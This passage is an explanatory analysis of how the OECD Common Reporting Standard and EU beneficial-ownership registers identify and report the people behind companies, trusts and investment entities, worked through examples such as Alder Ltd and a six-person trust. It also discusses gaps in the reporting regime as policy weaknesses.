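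The owners of bearer shares are even harder to identify, because the shares belong to whoever has the paper certificate and the owners' names don't have to appear in any register. The EU regulation bans companies from issuing new bearer shares. Companies must convert existing ones, immobilise them or deposit them with a financial institution by July 2029. Owners of any shares not dealt with by then lose their votes and dividends, and the company must cancel those shares a year later. The ban exempts listed companies and shares held through intermediaries.

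### What registers add

A beneficial-ownership register is an official list of the people who ultimately own or control companies. A 2015 directive required EU countries to set up these registers. Under the new regulation, banks must consult the register in addition to their other checks. If they conclude that an entry is wrong, they must ask the customer to correct it within 14 days.

The company supplies the information, so an owner who lies to a bank can enter the same lie in the register. The register still makes lying harder, because the company has to report changes within 28 days and check its information at least once a year, and several banks may compare the same entry with what they know. Latvia's register, which Transparency International EU recommends as a model, shows the full chain of ownership with dates of birth and identity numbers. A bank could use it to trace a Latvian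 company's owners without relying on an ownership chart from the customer.

These registers have often not covered companies from outside the EU. From July 2027, a non-EU company that becomes the customer of a bank in a member state will have to register its beneficial owners there. Germany and Latvia already require this. If Alder opened an account in Luxembourg after that date, it would have to name its owners in Luxembourg's register, regardless of British Virgin Islands law. The EU is also linking the national registers through a European platform so authorities can look up owners across borders, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

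The public has less access to the registers than it did a few years ago. A 2018 directive opened them to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The sixth anti-money-laundering directive, adopted in 2024, gives access to people with a "legitimate interest". Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that the directive presumes such an interest for journalists, civil society groups and academics who work on money laundering and related crimes. They should get general access without having to apply case by case.

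Member states have been slow to put this into practice. They had to provide the access by 10 July 2025, but Law360 (2025) reported in September that 11 of them, including Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden, had not confirmed doing so. Czechia closed its public register completely on 17 December 2025 until it could set up the new procedures, according to Kyckr, a company that sells business-register data. Further rules on the registers were due by 10 July 2026, the day Malta's took effect, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer requests based on a legitimate interest within 12 working days.

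The directive gives banks access to the registers without proof of a legitimate interest, so they can still use them after the court's ruling. But the ruling reduced the number of outsiders who can look for false entries. A journalist who recognises Mr Diaz as somebody's driver may be more likely to expose the arrangement than a bank clerk who has only his passport. That exposure would give the bank a reason to doubt its own file.

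## Naming the controlling persons of a trust or foundation

In a trust, a person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee, who must hold and manage it for the benefit of other people, called the beneficiaries. Nobody holds shares in a trust, so an ownership percentage cannot identify the people behind it. The trustee has legal title to all the property but may not treat it as his own, and a beneficiary may have no right to any particular part of it.

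Some trusts also have a protector, who supervises the trustee and may, for example, have to approve payments to beneficiaries. A trust is a legal relationship between these people and has no legal personality, as the Hong Kong Inland Revenue Department's *Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information* explains. The CRS still treats a trust as an entity, so the trust itself can be an account holder.

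The bank looks through a trust to its controlling persons only if the trust is passive. A charity, or a trust that runs a business, can be active, and a trust is usually a financial institution itself if another financial institution manages its investments. The BVI International Tax Authority, which administers the CRS in the British Virgin Islands, points out that the OECD's handbook doesn't require a bank to look through an account holder just because it is a trust.

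### Everyone with a role in the trust

For a passive trust, the OECD commentary requires the bank to treat all of these people as controlling persons:

- the settlor
- the trustee
- the protector, if there is one
- the beneficiaries, or the class of beneficiaries
- any other individual who has ultimate effective control over the trust

Only the last entry on the list depends on actual control. The bank names the settlor, trustee, protector and beneficiaries even if they have no influence, so it doesn't have to work out who really makes the decisions. It has to go through the whole list for a trust, whereas for a company it can stop once it has found someone who controls it through ownership.

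The bank reports the settlor whether he kept the right to cancel the trust and take the property back or gave up every right over it for good. This includes people who have really given their property away, but a test based on formal rights would be easy to get around, because a settlor can sign away every power in the trust deed and still expect the trustee to do as he asks.

One person may have several roles in a trust, such as settlor and beneficiary. Under the OECD's amended commentary, the bank reports all of them if anti-money-laundering rules require it to identify those roles. For a company, it reports only the person's highest-ranking role. The change applies to accounts reported for 2026 onwards, according to Rosemont International's *OECD CRS 2026*, a commercial guide. Roles matter to the tax authority that receives the report because a French settlor may have moved undeclared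 money into the trust, while a French trustee may just be earning a fee.

### Foundations and similar arrangements

A foundation has no shareholders either, but it is a legal person. The founder gives it property, and a board manages the property for the people or purposes named in the founding documents. If the bank applied the test for companies, it would find no owner and might name the head of the board. The OECD commentary avoids this by requiring banks to use procedures similar to those for trusts, and to always treat the founder as a controlling person. It doesn't specify the other equivalents, but by analogy, the board members correspond to trustees, and anyone with the power to supervise the board corresponds to a protector.

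For other legal arrangements, such as the *fideicomiso*, a trust-like arrangement in Spanish-speaking countries, the bank names whoever holds the equivalent positions. The amended commentary adds a rule for accounts where one person owns the assets and another has the right to use them and take the income. The bank may treat the two as joint account holders or as controlling persons of a trust.

### When the settlor is a company

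Suppose a company, Cedar Ltd, puts money into a trust. If the bank recorded only Cedar as the settlor, it would not know whose money it was. The commentary therefore requires the bank to identify Cedar's controlling persons and report them as controlling persons of the trust. The OECD's 2018 handbook and its *CRS-related Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) both state that the bank must do this every year, not just in the year when Cedar provides the money.

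To find the people behind Cedar, the bank goes back to the ownership test for companies. The law firm Collas Crill reads the 2018 handbook as confirming that the 25% threshold is enough in most cases. This puts a threshold back into a rule that was meant to have none. Relatives who split Cedar into small enough stakes can go unreported, like the five who owned Alder, unless they have another role in the trust. Tax Justice Network's *No, the proposals are not enough* (2022), a response to an FATF consultation, argued that no threshold should apply when a company is a party to a trust. Banks would then have to trace every small shareholder of such a company, which is manageable for a family holding company but not for a large business.

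A nominee settlor is harder to deal with. The Tax Justice Network distinguishes the legal settlor, whose name is on the trust deed, from the economic settlor, who actually owned the assets, and wanted the FATF's definition to cover both. The CRS commentary mentions only "the settlor", although its stated reason for looking behind a corporate settlor is to establish the source of the funds. If the economic settlor still directs the trustee, the bank should name him as a person with ultimate control. If he has no further role in the trust, the bank may have no ground for naming him, even if it knows about him.

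### Discretionary beneficiaries

A mandatory beneficiary has an enforceable right to a set amount at a set time, such as $50,000 a year. A discretionary beneficiary receives money only if the trustee decides to pay it. If the trustee refuses, the most she can ask a court to do is make the trustee consider her case. Under the standard rule, the bank reports both kinds of beneficiary every year, even if they have received nothing.

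Governments may let banks report a passive trust's discretionary beneficiaries only in years when those beneficiaries receive a distribution. Hong Kong allows this, but its Inland Revenue Department requires a bank that uses the option to have a procedure for finding out about distributions, such as a notice from the trustee.

The option protects the privacy of people who may never receive anything from the trust. It also lets money build up for years without the knowledge of the beneficiaries' tax authorities. Suppose the settlor, trustee and protector live in the bank's country, and only the beneficiaries live abroad. A bank that uses the option reports nobody until the trustee pays a beneficiary, which could be decades later. Under the standard rule, the tax authorities of any beneficiaries named in the deed would learn about the account in the first year.

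Since so much can depend on whether there has been a distribution, the OECD's amended commentary also counts indirect ones. The trust makes an indirect distribution if it

- pays a beneficiary's tuition fees or repays her loan,
- lends her money interest-free or below the market rate, or
- writes off a loan that it made to her.

The person to report is the one who benefits, so in the first case it is the student, not the university. A bank will find this hard to apply without the trustee's help. It can see a payment to a university but not whose fees it covers, and no money moves when a trustee writes off a loan. The Tax Justice Network would go further and count anyone who uses the trust's property, such as a house or a yacht.

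### Beneficiaries whom nobody has identified yet

A trust deed can describe a class of beneficiaries, such as "the grandchildren of A", without naming anyone, and some members may not have been born yet. The bank needs enough information to identify a member when the trustee pays her or when she intends to exercise a right to the property, but it does not have to report every possible member of the class. When either event happens, the bank treats it as a change of circumstances and establishes who she is and where she is tax resident.

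So the wording of the deed can affect what the bank reports, even when the same people stand to benefit. If the settlor lists three adult grandchildren by name, the bank must report all three every year under the standard rule. If the deed refers only to "my grandchildren", the bank can wait until one of them receives something, even in a country that does not offer the option for discretionary beneficiaries.

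### When the trustee is a company

Professional trustees are often companies. The Hong Kong guidance requires the bank to name the individuals who ultimately control any entity that serves as settlor, trustee, protector or beneficiary. The OECD commentary states this duty explicitly only for settlors, though the commentary also covers anyone who ultimately controls the trust through a chain of companies.

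A woman who owns a trust company that serves 500 families may be a controlling person of 500 trusts, and each bank attributes the full balance of the account to her although none of the money is hers. JD Supra's *The OECD Issues an Updated CRS Implementation Handbook* lists the treatment of trustees among the "troubling conclusions" that the 2018 edition left in place. This is less of a problem now that banks have to report each controlling person's role, because her tax authority can set aside the reports that describe her only as a trustee.

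A trust can also become a financial institution if its corporate trustee is one and manages the trust's investments. To get around this, a law or accounting firm may set up a trust, supply a trustee company and collect a single fee for everything, so that the trustee company appears to have no income from managing investments. The OECD still counts the part of the fee that pays for the trustee's work as the trustee's income.

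### Two ways of reporting the same trust

If a trust is passive, its bank reports the controlling persons. The bank attributes the entire account balance to each of them, along with everything paid into the account, such as interest and dividends.

If the trust is a financial institution, the bank doesn't report these people. The trust itself reports everyone who has an "equity interest" in it, which for a trust means the settlor, the beneficiaries and anyone else with ultimate effective control. The Hong Kong guidance includes the trustee in that last group, and the OECD requires the trust to include the protector whether or not he has any real control. The people on the two lists are therefore mostly the same, but there are some differences:

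- The trust reports a discretionary beneficiary only in years when she receives a distribution. For a passive trust, this is only an option.
- The trust also reports people who have lent it money, with the amount of the loan. A lender is not a controlling person of a passive trust just because of the loan.
- Under the Hong Kong guidance, the trust does not have to look behind a settlor or beneficiary that is itself a financial institution. A bank that is looking through a passive entity has to continue past any financial institution in the chain of ownership.

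The reported value also depends on the person's role. According to the Hong Kong Inland Revenue Department, a trust that does not calculate a separate value for each person's interest reports the total value of all trust property for the settlor, for mandatory beneficiaries and for anyone with ultimate control. For a discretionary beneficiary, it reports a value of nil and the amount the beneficiary received. A trust that never revalues its property may instead use the value when the person acquired the interest, even if that was decades ago.

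A trust has no staff, so in practice the trustee prepares its reports. A trustee that is itself a reporting financial institution can also take over legal responsibility for them, which an ordinary service provider cannot do. The trustee must then report the same information to the same country as the trust would have, and identify the trust. If a trust has trustees in several participating countries, it may have to report in each of them.

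### An example with six people

Suppose a woman in France has set up a trust that owns a $4 million portfolio at a bank in Luxembourg and an empty house worth $1 million. The trustee is a professional, a lawyer who lives in Jersey, and the protector lives in Ireland. The deed names three discretionary beneficiaries, who live in Spain, Germany and Italy. This year the portfolio earns $120,000 in interest and dividends, and the trustee pays $50,000 to the beneficiary in Spain. All these countries exchange information with each other.

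If the lawyer chooses the investments herself, the trust is passive and the bank reports. If she authorizes the bank to manage the portfolio, the trust becomes a financial institution resident in Jersey, and she files its reports there. The table omits any report on the trust itself and is based on the bank following the standard rule for discretionary beneficiaries.

| Person | Passive trust: the bank reports to Luxembourg | Financial institution: the trust reports to Jersey |
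|---|---|---|
| Settlor (France) | $4 million, income of $120,000 | $5 million, no payments |
| Trustee (Jersey) | $4 million, income of $120,000 | No report, as she lives in Jersey |
| Protector (Ireland) | $4 million, income of $120,000 | $5 million, no payments |
| Beneficiary (Spain) | $4 million, income of $120,000 | Nil, payment of $50,000 |
| Beneficiary (Germany) | $4 million, income of $120,000 | No report this year |
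| Beneficiary (Italy) | $4 million, income of $120,000 | No report this year |

The bank reports six people and the trust reports three. If the bank used the option for discretionary beneficiaries, it would leave out the beneficiaries in Germany and Italy too and report four people.

If the bank reports, Spain learns that one of its residents may benefit from a $4 million account, but not about the $50,000 she received. If the trust reports, Spain learns about the $50,000 but not how large the trust is. France gets better information if the trust reports, because the trust's figure includes the house, which the bank may not know exists.

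If the trustee pays nobody next year, the trust leaves the Spanish beneficiary out of its report. Leaving her out does not count as closing her account unless the trust has permanently excluded her from future payments. Spain therefore can't tell from her absence from the report whether she still has an interest in the trust.

### Whether the bank or the trustee should report

A trustee knows more about a trust than its bank does. She has the deed, decides who gets paid, and knows about benefits that never pass through the account, such as the use of a house. Much of what the bank knows about the trust comes from her, so requiring the bank to report adds a step where information can be lost. The trust's report also comes closer to what each person received, while the bank tells Germany that a man who may never receive anything is connected to $4 million.

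The argument against relying on the trustee is that the settlor usually chooses her, and she has to report the settlor. A settlor with undeclared money can appoint a friend or look for a trustee who will not ask questions. A bank also wants to keep the client happy, but it is a separate institution with its own supervisor. If the trustee of a passive trust leaves someone off the list and the bank later sees regular transfers to that person, the bank has reason to ask about them. If the trust is instead a financial institution, the bank does not have to compare the transfers with a list of controlling persons for the CRS.

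How much this matters depends on the trustee. A licensed firm with hundreds of clients would risk its business by hiding one of them, whereas a settlor's cousin has much less to lose. The same CRS rules on who reports apply to both. In the example, the lawyer moves the reporting duty from the bank to the trust by signing an investment mandate, so Germany and Italy stop receiving reports.

The two treatments also tend to produce different errors. The bank may report people who owe no tax, but their tax authorities can check and close the file. If a trustee leaves out a settlor, the settlor's tax authority receives nothing to check. Reporting by the bank is therefore safer for finding hidden money, though the trustee's figures are often more useful for working out how much tax a beneficiary owes.

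## Deciding whether the account is reportable and what the report says

Once a bank has identified the people behind a passive entity, it has to find out where each of them is tax resident. The account is reportable if at least one of them is resident in a country to which the bank's own country sends information. This applies even if that person and the entity are resident in the same country.

Suppose Alder Ltd, the British Virgin Islands company from the ownership examples, opened an account at a bank in Jersey before the CRS took effect there, and the account now holds $900,000. Ms Chen, who lives in France, owns 40% of Alder. The bank has classified Alder as passive and identified her as a controlling person.

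### How much evidence the bank needs

The evidence of residence a bank needs depends on the account's age and size. A pre-existing account is one that was open when the CRS took effect in the bank's country.

| Account | Evidence of a controlling person's tax residence |
|---|---|
| Pre-existing, up to $250,000 | None, if the exemption applies |
| Pre-existing, above $250,000 and up to $1 million | The bank's anti-money-laundering records or a self-certification |
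| Pre-existing, above $1 million | A self-certification |
| New, any amount | A self-certification |

The OECD introduced the $250,000 exemption to save banks work, because entities' accounts take longer to review than individuals' accounts. Under the OECD's legal text, small accounts are exempt unless the bank chooses otherwise, but under the commentary they are exempt only if the government allows it and the bank chooses to use the exemption. A bank that has made no choice therefore has to check its national law.

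Only the balance on 31 December counts. If Alder had $400,000 in the account in November and moved $160,000 elsewhere before the end of the year, the account would be below the threshold. Once the balance is above $250,000 at the end of a year, the bank has until the end of the next year to review the account. Some wealth goes unreported because of this exemption.

New accounts have no exemption because banks can ask for a self-certification when the customer opens the account, but the OECD lets governments treat some new accounts of existing customers as pre-existing. The bank must then combine the old and new accounts when it applies the thresholds, and opening the new account must not require further information from the customer, except for CRS purposes.

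The $1 million threshold applies only to evidence about the controlling persons, not to the classification of Alder as active or passive. Below that threshold, HMRC's *Due Diligence* guidance still lets banks ask for a certification of the owner's residence.

Since Alder has $900,000, the bank can rely on its anti-money-laundering records for Ms Chen. If they contain her current address in Lyon, the bank can treat her as resident in France without asking her. But a bank collects an address mainly to identify a customer, and the address may be years old. If the records still have her former address in Singapore, the bank may report her to Singapore instead of France.

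### Signs of residence in the bank's files

If the bank cannot get a self-certification for a pre-existing account above $1 million, it falls back on signs of foreign residence in its records. The OECD's legal text lists six:

- a record identifying the person as resident in a reportable country
- a current home or mailing address there
- a telephone number there, and none in the bank's own country
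- standing instructions to transfer money to an account there
- a power of attorney or signing authority for someone with an address there
- an instruction to hold mail, or a "care of" address there, if the bank has no other address

When an individual holds an account directly, the bank normally has to treat her as resident in a country if any of the first five items on the list links her to it, unless the bank has evidence to the contrary. The commentary requires the bank to use the same list for controlling persons. If the records link the person to several countries, the bank may have to report her to all of them.

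This fallback works best against careless owners. An owner who uses a Jersey telephone number and the address of a Jersey law firm may leave nothing in the bank's files that links them to France.

### Certifying where a controlling person lives

A self-certification for a controlling person must contain the person's name, address, date of birth, every country of tax residence, and taxpayer number in each reportable country. The bank may fill in everything except the countries of residence from its own records. A director of Alder can certify Ms Chen's residence on the same form as the company's classification, so she does not have to sign it.

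The form has no expiry date. On the template published by ANAF, the certification remains valid until circumstances change, and the signatory promises to notify the bank when they do. If Ms Chen certified in 2018 that she lived in Singapore and then moved to France, the bank might not learn of the move unless she told it.

The bank also needs a good reason to doubt a certification. Suppose Ms Chen has certified that she is resident only in Monaco. According to the OECD commentary, neither a French telephone number nor a power of attorney for a relative in France would be enough on its own to make the certification unreliable. A French home address would contradict it. If she had not returned the certification form, the telephone number would count as a sign of French residence.

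If the bank has reason to doubt the form and gets neither a new one nor a reasonable explanation, it goes back to the signs in its records. The rule is stricter for the company's own residence, because the bank must then treat the company as resident in both countries.

The OECD's amended commentary adds specific warning signs. A form without a taxpayer number is unreliable if the OECD's published information shows that the country gives one to every tax resident. The bank does not have to check that the number has the right format. Some countries sell citizenship or residence rights to people who invest there or pay a fee. The OECD regards such a scheme as potentially high-risk if the buyer pays little tax on foreign financial assets and does not need to spend much time in the country.

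If the bank doubts a certification because the person claims residence in a country with a high-risk scheme, it should investigate further before relying on it. It might ask whether she bought her residence rights, whether she holds any in other countries, where else she spent more than 90 days in the past year, and where she filed her tax returns. The bank could still accept a false answer, but copies of tax returns would be harder to fake than an answer on a form.

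### The report on Alder

If the bank establishes that Ms Chen is resident in France, it reports the account to Jersey's tax authority, which sends the information to France. The table below shows what the report might contain under the rules before the recent amendments, with invented figures for the year's income.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Financial institution | The Jersey bank's name and identifying number |
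| Account number | The number the bank uses for Alder's account |
| Account holder | Alder Ltd, its address, its residence in the British Virgin Islands, and its taxpayer number if it has one |
| Type of account holder | CRS101 |
| Controlling person | Ms Chen, her address, residence in France, French taxpayer number and date of birth |
| Type of controlling person | CRS801 (ownership), if available |
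| Balance on 31 December | $900,000 |
| Dividends | $18,000 |
| Interest | $4,000 |
| Proceeds of selling securities | $150,000 |

The bank reports these amounts in the currency of the account. It includes Ms Chen's place of birth only if domestic law requires it to collect and report this and its searchable records contain it. For a pre-existing account, her taxpayer number and date of birth can also be missing, but the bank must then genuinely try to get them at least once a year until the end of the second year after it identified the account as reportable. It does not have to block the account if Ms Chen ignores its letters.

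The figures give France reason to ask questions, but not enough information to work out what tax she owes. If Alder received $150,000 for shares that had cost $140,000, the gain was $10,000, but the report contains only the $150,000. The balance can also be misleading, because the bank does not subtract debts connected with the account. If Alder had borrowed $300,000 against its portfolio, the reported value would still be $900,000.

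The report usually gives the balance on a single date, although the OECD lets countries that already collected average balances keep doing so. If Alder closes the account during the year, the bank reports the closure but does not have to report the earlier balance. France would know the account had existed, but would have to check an earlier year's report or ask for more information to find out how much it had held.

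### Why Ms Chen's report shows the whole balance

The bank attributes the entire $900,000 to Ms Chen, not just her 40% ($360,000), and does not report her percentage. It also attributes the full amount to each controlling person of a trust.

Under this rule, the bank doesn't have to work out what each person would receive if Alder were wound up. That could be difficult, because a controlling person may have a veto, a right to profits or a job as managing director instead of a simple shareholding. If banks reported only the share each owner declared, an owner could also understate hers to reduce the reported amount. The drawback of the rule is that France starts with a figure two and a half times too high, and Ms Chen may have to prove that most of the money is not hers.

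The error grows when there are several controlling persons. Suppose Mr Diaz lives in Spain and controls Birch, which owns the other 60% of Alder. The bank reports the full $900,000 for each person, Ms Chen as a resident of France and Mr Diaz as a resident of Spain. The reports add up to $1.8 million, twice what the account contains.

France cannot see this from its own report. Under the OECD's *Common Reporting Standard User Guide* (2017), which explains the file format, each country receives a separate report in which the only controlling persons listed are its own residents. The report to France contains Alder and Ms Chen but not Mr Diaz, so it would look the same if Ms Chen owned the whole company.

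The double counting is large enough to matter for statistics. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction based on Danish data. If Denmark receives reports on both a passive entity and its controlling persons, the correction drops the entity's report. It then keeps only the reports on controlling persons who benefit from the money and divides the balance equally among them. For accounts that individuals held in financial centres, directly or through passive entities, this reduced the total by 41%.

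The 41% is an estimate, because the correction assumes that all owners have equal shares and that all of them appear in Denmark's data. The correction would not work for Alder, because France and Spain each receive one report and would each divide $900,000 by one. To correct the total, somebody would have to combine the two countries' data, or the bank would have to report how many controlling persons it had found.

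### Account-holder codes and the countries that receive them

The report on Alder carries the code CRS101, for a passive entity with a reportable controlling person. The other two codes are for entities that are themselves reportable. CRS102 is for active ones, as Boas and colleagues explain, and CRS103 is for passive ones.

The bank checks Alder's residence and Ms Chen's separately, so one account can lead to two reports with different codes. Here is what France and Ireland would receive depending on where Alder is resident, assuming Ms Chen is resident in France and the account is in Jersey.

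| Alder's status and residence | France receives | Ireland receives |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, British Virgin Islands | CRS101 on Alder and Ms Chen | Nothing |
| Passive, Ireland | CRS101 on Alder and Ms Chen | CRS103 on Alder |
| Passive, France | CRS101 on Alder and Ms Chen, possibly with a separate CRS103 on Alder | Nothing |
| Active, Ireland | Nothing | CRS102 on Alder |
| Active, France | CRS102 on Alder | Nothing |

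If Alder is passive and resident in Ireland, Ireland and France each receive a report of the full $900,000, so the reported total is again twice the real amount, even if Ms Chen is the only controlling person. The CRS103 report sent to Ireland shows that the company has money in Jersey but does not name her. Only the report sent to France identifies her as the person behind the company.

If Alder and Ms Chen are both resident in France, the OECD guide lets the bank file either a single CRS101 report or separate CRS101 and CRS103 reports. A French official who finds two reports, each showing $900,000, has to check the account numbers to tell whether they cover one account or two.

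A CRS103 report can also arrive without a matching CRS101 report. If Alder were resident in Ireland and Ms Chen lived in Jersey, where the account is, the bank would report only the company. The same would happen if she lived in a country outside the CRS.

### What the amendments add

The amended rules require banks to include more information about how they identified a controlling person. For Alder's account, the main additions are

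- Ms Chen's role, which in her case is ownership
- whether the bank has a valid self-certification for her
- whether the account is new or pre-existing
- what type of account it is

The file format already had codes for roles, from CRS801 for an owner of a company to CRS813 for a person with some other role in an arrangement similar to a trust. The 2017 guide required banks to use them only "when available". Even with the role included, France cannot see that Ms Chen owns 40%.

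The bank used its anti-money-laundering records for Ms Chen, so the report would show that the account was pre-existing and that the bank had no valid certification for her. France could then treat the stated residence with more caution. Singapore could do the same if it received the report because of her old address, and might find that she had moved away.

Individuals, like companies, must now declare every tax residence. If Ms Chen is resident in both France and Belgium under their domestic laws, she must name both, and the bank reports the full $900,000 for each country. The rule applies when a customer is documented or redocumented after the change, so an older form naming only one country may stay in use for some time.

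The amendments also create a fallback for new accounts without a self-certification. Under the 2014 commentary, a bank could use only that form to decide whether a new account's controlling persons were reportable. In exceptional cases, the bank now temporarily applies the procedures for pre-existing accounts.

Suppose Alder opens another account in November 2026 with $600,000, and the certification for Ms Chen has not arrived when the bank prepares its report. The bank can use the French address in its anti-money-laundering file and report her to France. It still labels the account as new, marks the certification as missing, and has to get it. If the file contained no sign of a foreign residence, it might be that no country would learn about her until the certification arrived.

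### When the changes take effect

Most jurisdictions aimed to apply the amendments from 1 January 2026 and exchange the first reports under them in 2027, according to Rosemont International. South Africa's version took effect on 1 March 2026, as Acts Online's *OECD Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Information in Tax Matters* (2025) shows. Trinidad and Tobago is keeping the old file format until 31 December 2026, according to its Inland Revenue Division's *CRS XML Schemas*.

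The Cayman Islands has introduced the changes in stages. The amended regulations took effect there on 1 January 2026, and Conyers' *Common Reporting Standard*, a law firm's guide to them, gives 30 June 2027 as the deadline for reports on 2026. Maples Group's *CRS 2.0 in the Cayman Islands* sets out when each requirement begins:

| Requirement | Start |
|---|---|
| Customers must declare every tax residence | 1 January 2026 |
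| Reports show the type of account, whether it is joint, and whether the account holder gave a valid self-certification | 2027 |
| Reports show a controlling person's role and whether there is a valid self-certification for her | 2028 |

For accounts that existed on 31 December 2025, institutions can leave out the roles for two reporting cycles unless the roles are in their electronically searchable data. The new self-certification forms also require a date of birth, place of birth and taxpayer number for every controlling person, reportable or not, and a form that omits a mandatory field is invalid.

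Because of these delays, a tax authority that receives a Cayman report in 2027 may still be unable to tell whether the controlling person owns the company or only works for it.

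## When the entity, not the bank, must report its owners

A bank does not report the owners of a company that is itself a financial institution, because under the CRS the company is supposed to report them itself. That makes sense for an insurer or a large investment fund. But the CRS also classifies many private companies as financial institutions, including some with one shareholder, no staff and no assets except a portfolio of shares.

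### Two kinds of investment entity

These private companies qualify as investment entities, a category with two parts.

One part covers firms whose business is trading securities, currencies or derivatives for customers, managing their portfolios, or otherwise looking after their money. At least half of the firm's gross income must come from this work, normally measured over three years. Examples include fund managers and many professional trustee companies.

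The other part covers managed investment entities, which don't need any customers. An entity belongs here if it meets two conditions:

- At least half of its gross income comes from investing or trading in financial assets.
- Another financial institution manages it.

The manager must be a bank, a custodian, an insurer or a firm that invests for customers. It cannot be another managed investment entity, according to *The application of the Common Reporting Standard to corporate trustees* (2019), guidance from Inland Revenue, New Zealand's tax authority.

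Financial assets include shares, bonds, partnership interests and derivatives, but not land or buildings that the entity owns directly. A company that earns its income by renting out flats it owns directly is therefore not an investment entity, even if a professional manages the flats. It can be one if it owns the flats through a subsidiary, because shares in the subsidiary are financial assets and the income from them counts. Noked and Marcone say that guidance in the British Virgin Islands uses the underlying source of the income instead, which they think is inconsistent with the OECD's position.

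### What "managed by" means

A financial institution manages an entity if it has discretionary authority over the entity's assets, meaning it can buy and sell without asking the owner each time. A bank that only holds the shares and carries out the owner's orders does not manage the entity. Neither does an adviser who recommends trades but needs the owner's approval.

The OECD confirms in its FAQ, last updated in July 2025, that discretionary authority over part of the assets is enough. If several people and firms share the management, only one of them has to be a financial institution. The table applies these rules to a private company without employees.

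| What the company owns | Who makes the investment decisions | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Shares worth €5 million | The owner | Passive NFE |
| Shares worth €5 million | The owner, on a bank's advice | Passive NFE |
| Shares worth €5 million | A bank, at its own discretion | Managed investment entity |
| Shares worth €5 million | A bank for €500,000, the owner for the rest | Managed investment entity |
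| A block of flats that it lets | A property manager | Passive NFE |

The four companies with shares could have the same owner and the same bank, and they pose much the same risk of tax evasion. Yet the CRS requires the bank to report the owners of two of them, while the other two must report their own.

Small differences in how people organise a trust can have the same effect. In one of New Zealand's examples, a law firm's trustee company invests a trust's money but nobody charges for the service, so the trustee company isn't a financial institution. The trust isn't one either, unless a financial institution manages it.

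In another example, half of a trust's income comes from shares and half from a rented property. The trustee company looks after the property, and an investment manager with discretionary authority handles the shares. About 90% of the trustee company's fees are for the property and general administration, so it is not a financial institution, but the trust is one because of the investment manager.

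New Zealand also has an anti-avoidance rule under which an entity can be treated as a financial institution if someone arranged its affairs to avoid being one. The rule covers owners who want to avoid the paperwork, but not an owner who wants her company to be a financial institution so that the bank won't report her.

### How the duty moves from the bank to the owner

In the example from the start, a French resident owns a British Virgin Islands company with an account in Jersey. Suppose the Jersey bank manages the company's portfolio at its own discretion.

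1. The company certifies to the bank that it is a financial institution.
2. The bank compares the statement with its files and finds no reason to doubt it. The statement is true.
3. The bank files no CRS report on the company or the woman. It still has to identify her under anti-money-laundering law, so it may have her name, her passport and her French address on record.
4. The company has to carry out its own checks. Its "accounts" are the shares and debts that investors hold in it, so the woman is its account holder. The company must establish that she is tax resident in France and report her to the authorities in the British Virgin Islands.
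5. The British Virgin Islands passes the report to France.

If the company obeys the law, France may get a fuller report than it would from the bank. The 25% threshold does not apply to people who have invested in or lent money to an investment entity. If Alder, the company that five French relatives owned equally, were a managed investment entity, it would have to report all five, not just a managing director.

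| | Passive NFE | Managed investment entity |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the owners' tax residence | The Jersey bank | The company |
| Who reports them | The bank, to Jersey | The company, to the British Virgin Islands |
| Which people are covered | Controlling persons | Everyone with a share or a debt interest |
| Whose work a government must inspect | The bank's | The company's |

The woman controls the company, and it has no staff, so it cannot check or report anything unless she does it or pays someone to do it. The law therefore relies on her to report herself, and someone who has left the money off her French tax return is unlikely to report it in the Caribbean.

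Tax authorities prefer reports from a third party, such as an employer or a bank, because the third party usually gains little by hiding the income. Noked and Marcone cite many studies that find such reports more reliable than taxpayers' own declarations. The CRS was meant to extend third-party reporting to money held abroad, but when a company run by its owner is classified as a financial institution, the owner is back to self-reporting. A professional director or trustee might insist on filing, but an owner who wants to hide can choose not to appoint one.

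The bank has no duty to check whether another financial institution has filed its reports, and would struggle to do so. Noked and Marcone found in 2023 that countries applying the CRS did not publish searchable lists of their financial institutions. The Cayman Islands required institutions to register but gave them no number that a bank could look up. Hong Kong required registration only from institutions with at least one reportable account.

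The United States publishes a list of institutions that have registered under FATCA. For banks that rely on public information instead of a self-certification, the OECD's current guidance warns that an entity's presence on this list is not enough by itself to establish its status under the CRS. The warning does not require banks to find out whether the entity has reported its owners.

### Managed entities in countries outside the CRS

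The CRS has one safeguard against misuse of the category. The bank must treat a managed investment entity as passive if the entity is resident outside the participating jurisdictions. Such an entity has no CRS duty at home, so nobody would report its owners if the bank didn't.

For this purpose, an entity without a tax residence belongs to the country where it was formed, where its managers run it, or where a financial regulator supervises it.

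The safeguard applies, for example, to a private investment company in the United States that has a portfolio under a bank's discretionary management and an account in Jersey. The Jersey bank has to identify the individuals who control the company and report those who live in France or another reportable jurisdiction. The OECD relaxes the rule for regulated funds with many investors and for pension funds, if they take the form of trusts. When a bank opens a new account for one of these trusts, it can rely on the information it collected under anti-money-laundering rules that meet the FATF standard.

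The safeguard does not cover firms that invest for customers. A fund manager in a country outside the CRS still counts as a financial institution, so the bank doesn't have to identify its owners.

More importantly, the safeguard does not cover managed entities in jurisdictions that participate in the CRS, which include Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. The bank only has to establish which country the company is in. It does not have to ask whether the company has reported anyone or whether the authorities there inspect companies like it.

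So the safeguard also applies to fewer companies each time another country joins the CRS. As soon as the country becomes a participating jurisdiction, banks elsewhere can stop looking through its managed investment entities. If its authorities are slow to start checking those entities, other countries may learn less about the owners than before.

### When the company is in the owner's own country

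The rules leave another gap if the entity and its owner are resident in the same country. Suppose the woman is instead the sole shareholder of a French company, and the Jersey bank manages its portfolio. The bank reports nothing because the company is a financial institution in a participating jurisdiction. The company reports nothing either, because the CRS covers only foreign residents and she lives in France.

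If the company were passive, the Jersey bank would have to report the woman to France. Because the company is a financial institution, nobody files a CRS report at all, even if all the rules are followed. Noked points this out in *FATCA, CRS, and the Wrong Choice of Who to Regulate* (2018) and *Tax Evasion and Incomplete Tax Transparency* (2018). The second paper credits the tax specialist Mark Morris with describing a similar problem.

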